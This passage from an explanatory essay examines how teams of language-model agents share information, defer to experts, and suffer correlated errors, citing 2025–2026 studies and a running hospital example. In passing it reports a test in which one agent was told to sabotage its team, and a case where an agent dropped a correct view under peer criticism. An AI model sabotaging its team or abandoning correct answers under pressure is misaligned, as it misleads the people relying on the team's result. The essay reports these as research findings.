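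Li and colleagues then looked for where the groups failed. On 18 of the tasks, groups of GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly only 3.7% of the time. When the researchers automatically added everything each agent knew to its first message, the rate rose to 92.6%. The agents could combine the facts well once they had them. But if all the facts fit into a few messages, they also fit into one agent's context window, so there was little reason to divide them among several agents.

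A lighter remedy worked nearly as well. In two rounds of discussion, each agent had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the current favourite might be wrong. Each then summarised the strongest evidence and what remained uncertain before voting. GPT-4.1 groups using this procedure were right 80% of the time. Other simple remedies were less dependable. Asking one agent in four to disagree raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% on three tasks, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%. *Consilience* (2026) proposes deciding during the discussion when the agents should ask for missing evidence, challenge a conclusion or stop.

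Even when an agent speaks up, the others may give its view too little weight. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had four different models hold a discussion and compared the team with its best member. The teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% lower than that member. If the best member would have scored 80%, the team would have scored between 47% and 75%. Telling the teams which member was the expert didn't solve the problem, because they tended to compromise between expert and non-expert views. Larger teams did worse.

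Human groups usually do as well as their expert on this kind of task once they know who the expert is, according to earlier research that Pappu and colleagues cite. So an accurate directory seems to help people more than it helps these models. One advantage of the models' habit of compromise is that a single agent told to sabotage the team did little damage.

Other failures resemble those of badly run organisations. Cemri and colleagues published the best-known catalogue of these failures in 2025, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) summarises it. The catalogue sorts 1,642 records of agents at work, from seven multi-agent systems, into 14 kinds of failure under three headings: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives examples from forecasting. In one, an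 agent with a correct minority view gave it up when the others criticised it. In another, agents late in a chain produced a confident forecast without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' conclusion that better models won't be enough to prevent all of these failures, because even capable individuals can fail in a flawed organisation. The comparison by Kim, Gu and colleagues supports this. They found that mistakes multiplied 17.2-fold when agents worked without checking each other, but 4.4-fold when a central agent checked their work. Like the sailors on Hutchins's navigation teams, agents can check each other's work because they could have done the job themselves, but the system's designer has to make sure they check.

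### Shared blind spots

The geneticist has to explain a gene variant to the kidney specialist, but copies of one model already have the same information, including any that is false. Voting among the copies corrects random errors, which is why five answers beat one in the debate tests, but it doesn't correct errors that all the copies share.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

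*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. The errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas those of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation ρ, averaging them is worth as much as averaging this many independent forecasters:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

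Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1 independent forecasters, and three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2. Adding more models barely helps, because the total cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.77, or about 1.3. The limit for people at their lower correlation is 5.

A majority vote can even be less accurate than the group's best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Weaker models could outvote stronger ones, so shared errors may not explain the whole difference. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to select it.

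There may be less to gain from combining leading models. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested three models from different companies on 615 questions. Always picking the best of their three answers would have raised the average score from 88.4% to 92.8%. All three models did badly on 7% of the questions.

### What each kind of team gains and pays

| Team | What it gains | What it pays |
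|---|---|---|
| People and a model | Observations that the model lacks, and mistakes that differ from its own | Time, correct suggestions that people overrule, and perhaps the experts' own skills |
| Copies of one model | Parallel work, and more reading than one context window can hold | Several times as much computing, details lost in summaries, and shared blind spots |
| Different models | Some variety in their mistakes | The same costs as copies, plus the risk that weaker members drag down the best one |

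Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with the simplest arrangement that could work. For the hospital's patient, that is probably one model with the whole file, because the file fits in its context window and a second copy would add no information. If the doctors wanted to check thousands of published case reports for the same combination of gene variant and drugs, a team of agents could divide the reading and finish much sooner than one model.

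Neither arrangement would include what the doctors saw and felt when they examined the patient, or what the nurse knows about the scales. People can give the model this information, so they may improve its answer even if they are worse at diagnosis and don't make the final choice. If the pharmacologist and the model then disagree about a dose, somebody has to decide between them. The hotel review and bird examples suggest that this should be someone who is good at choosing doses, so the hospital has a reason to keep its pharmacologist in practice.
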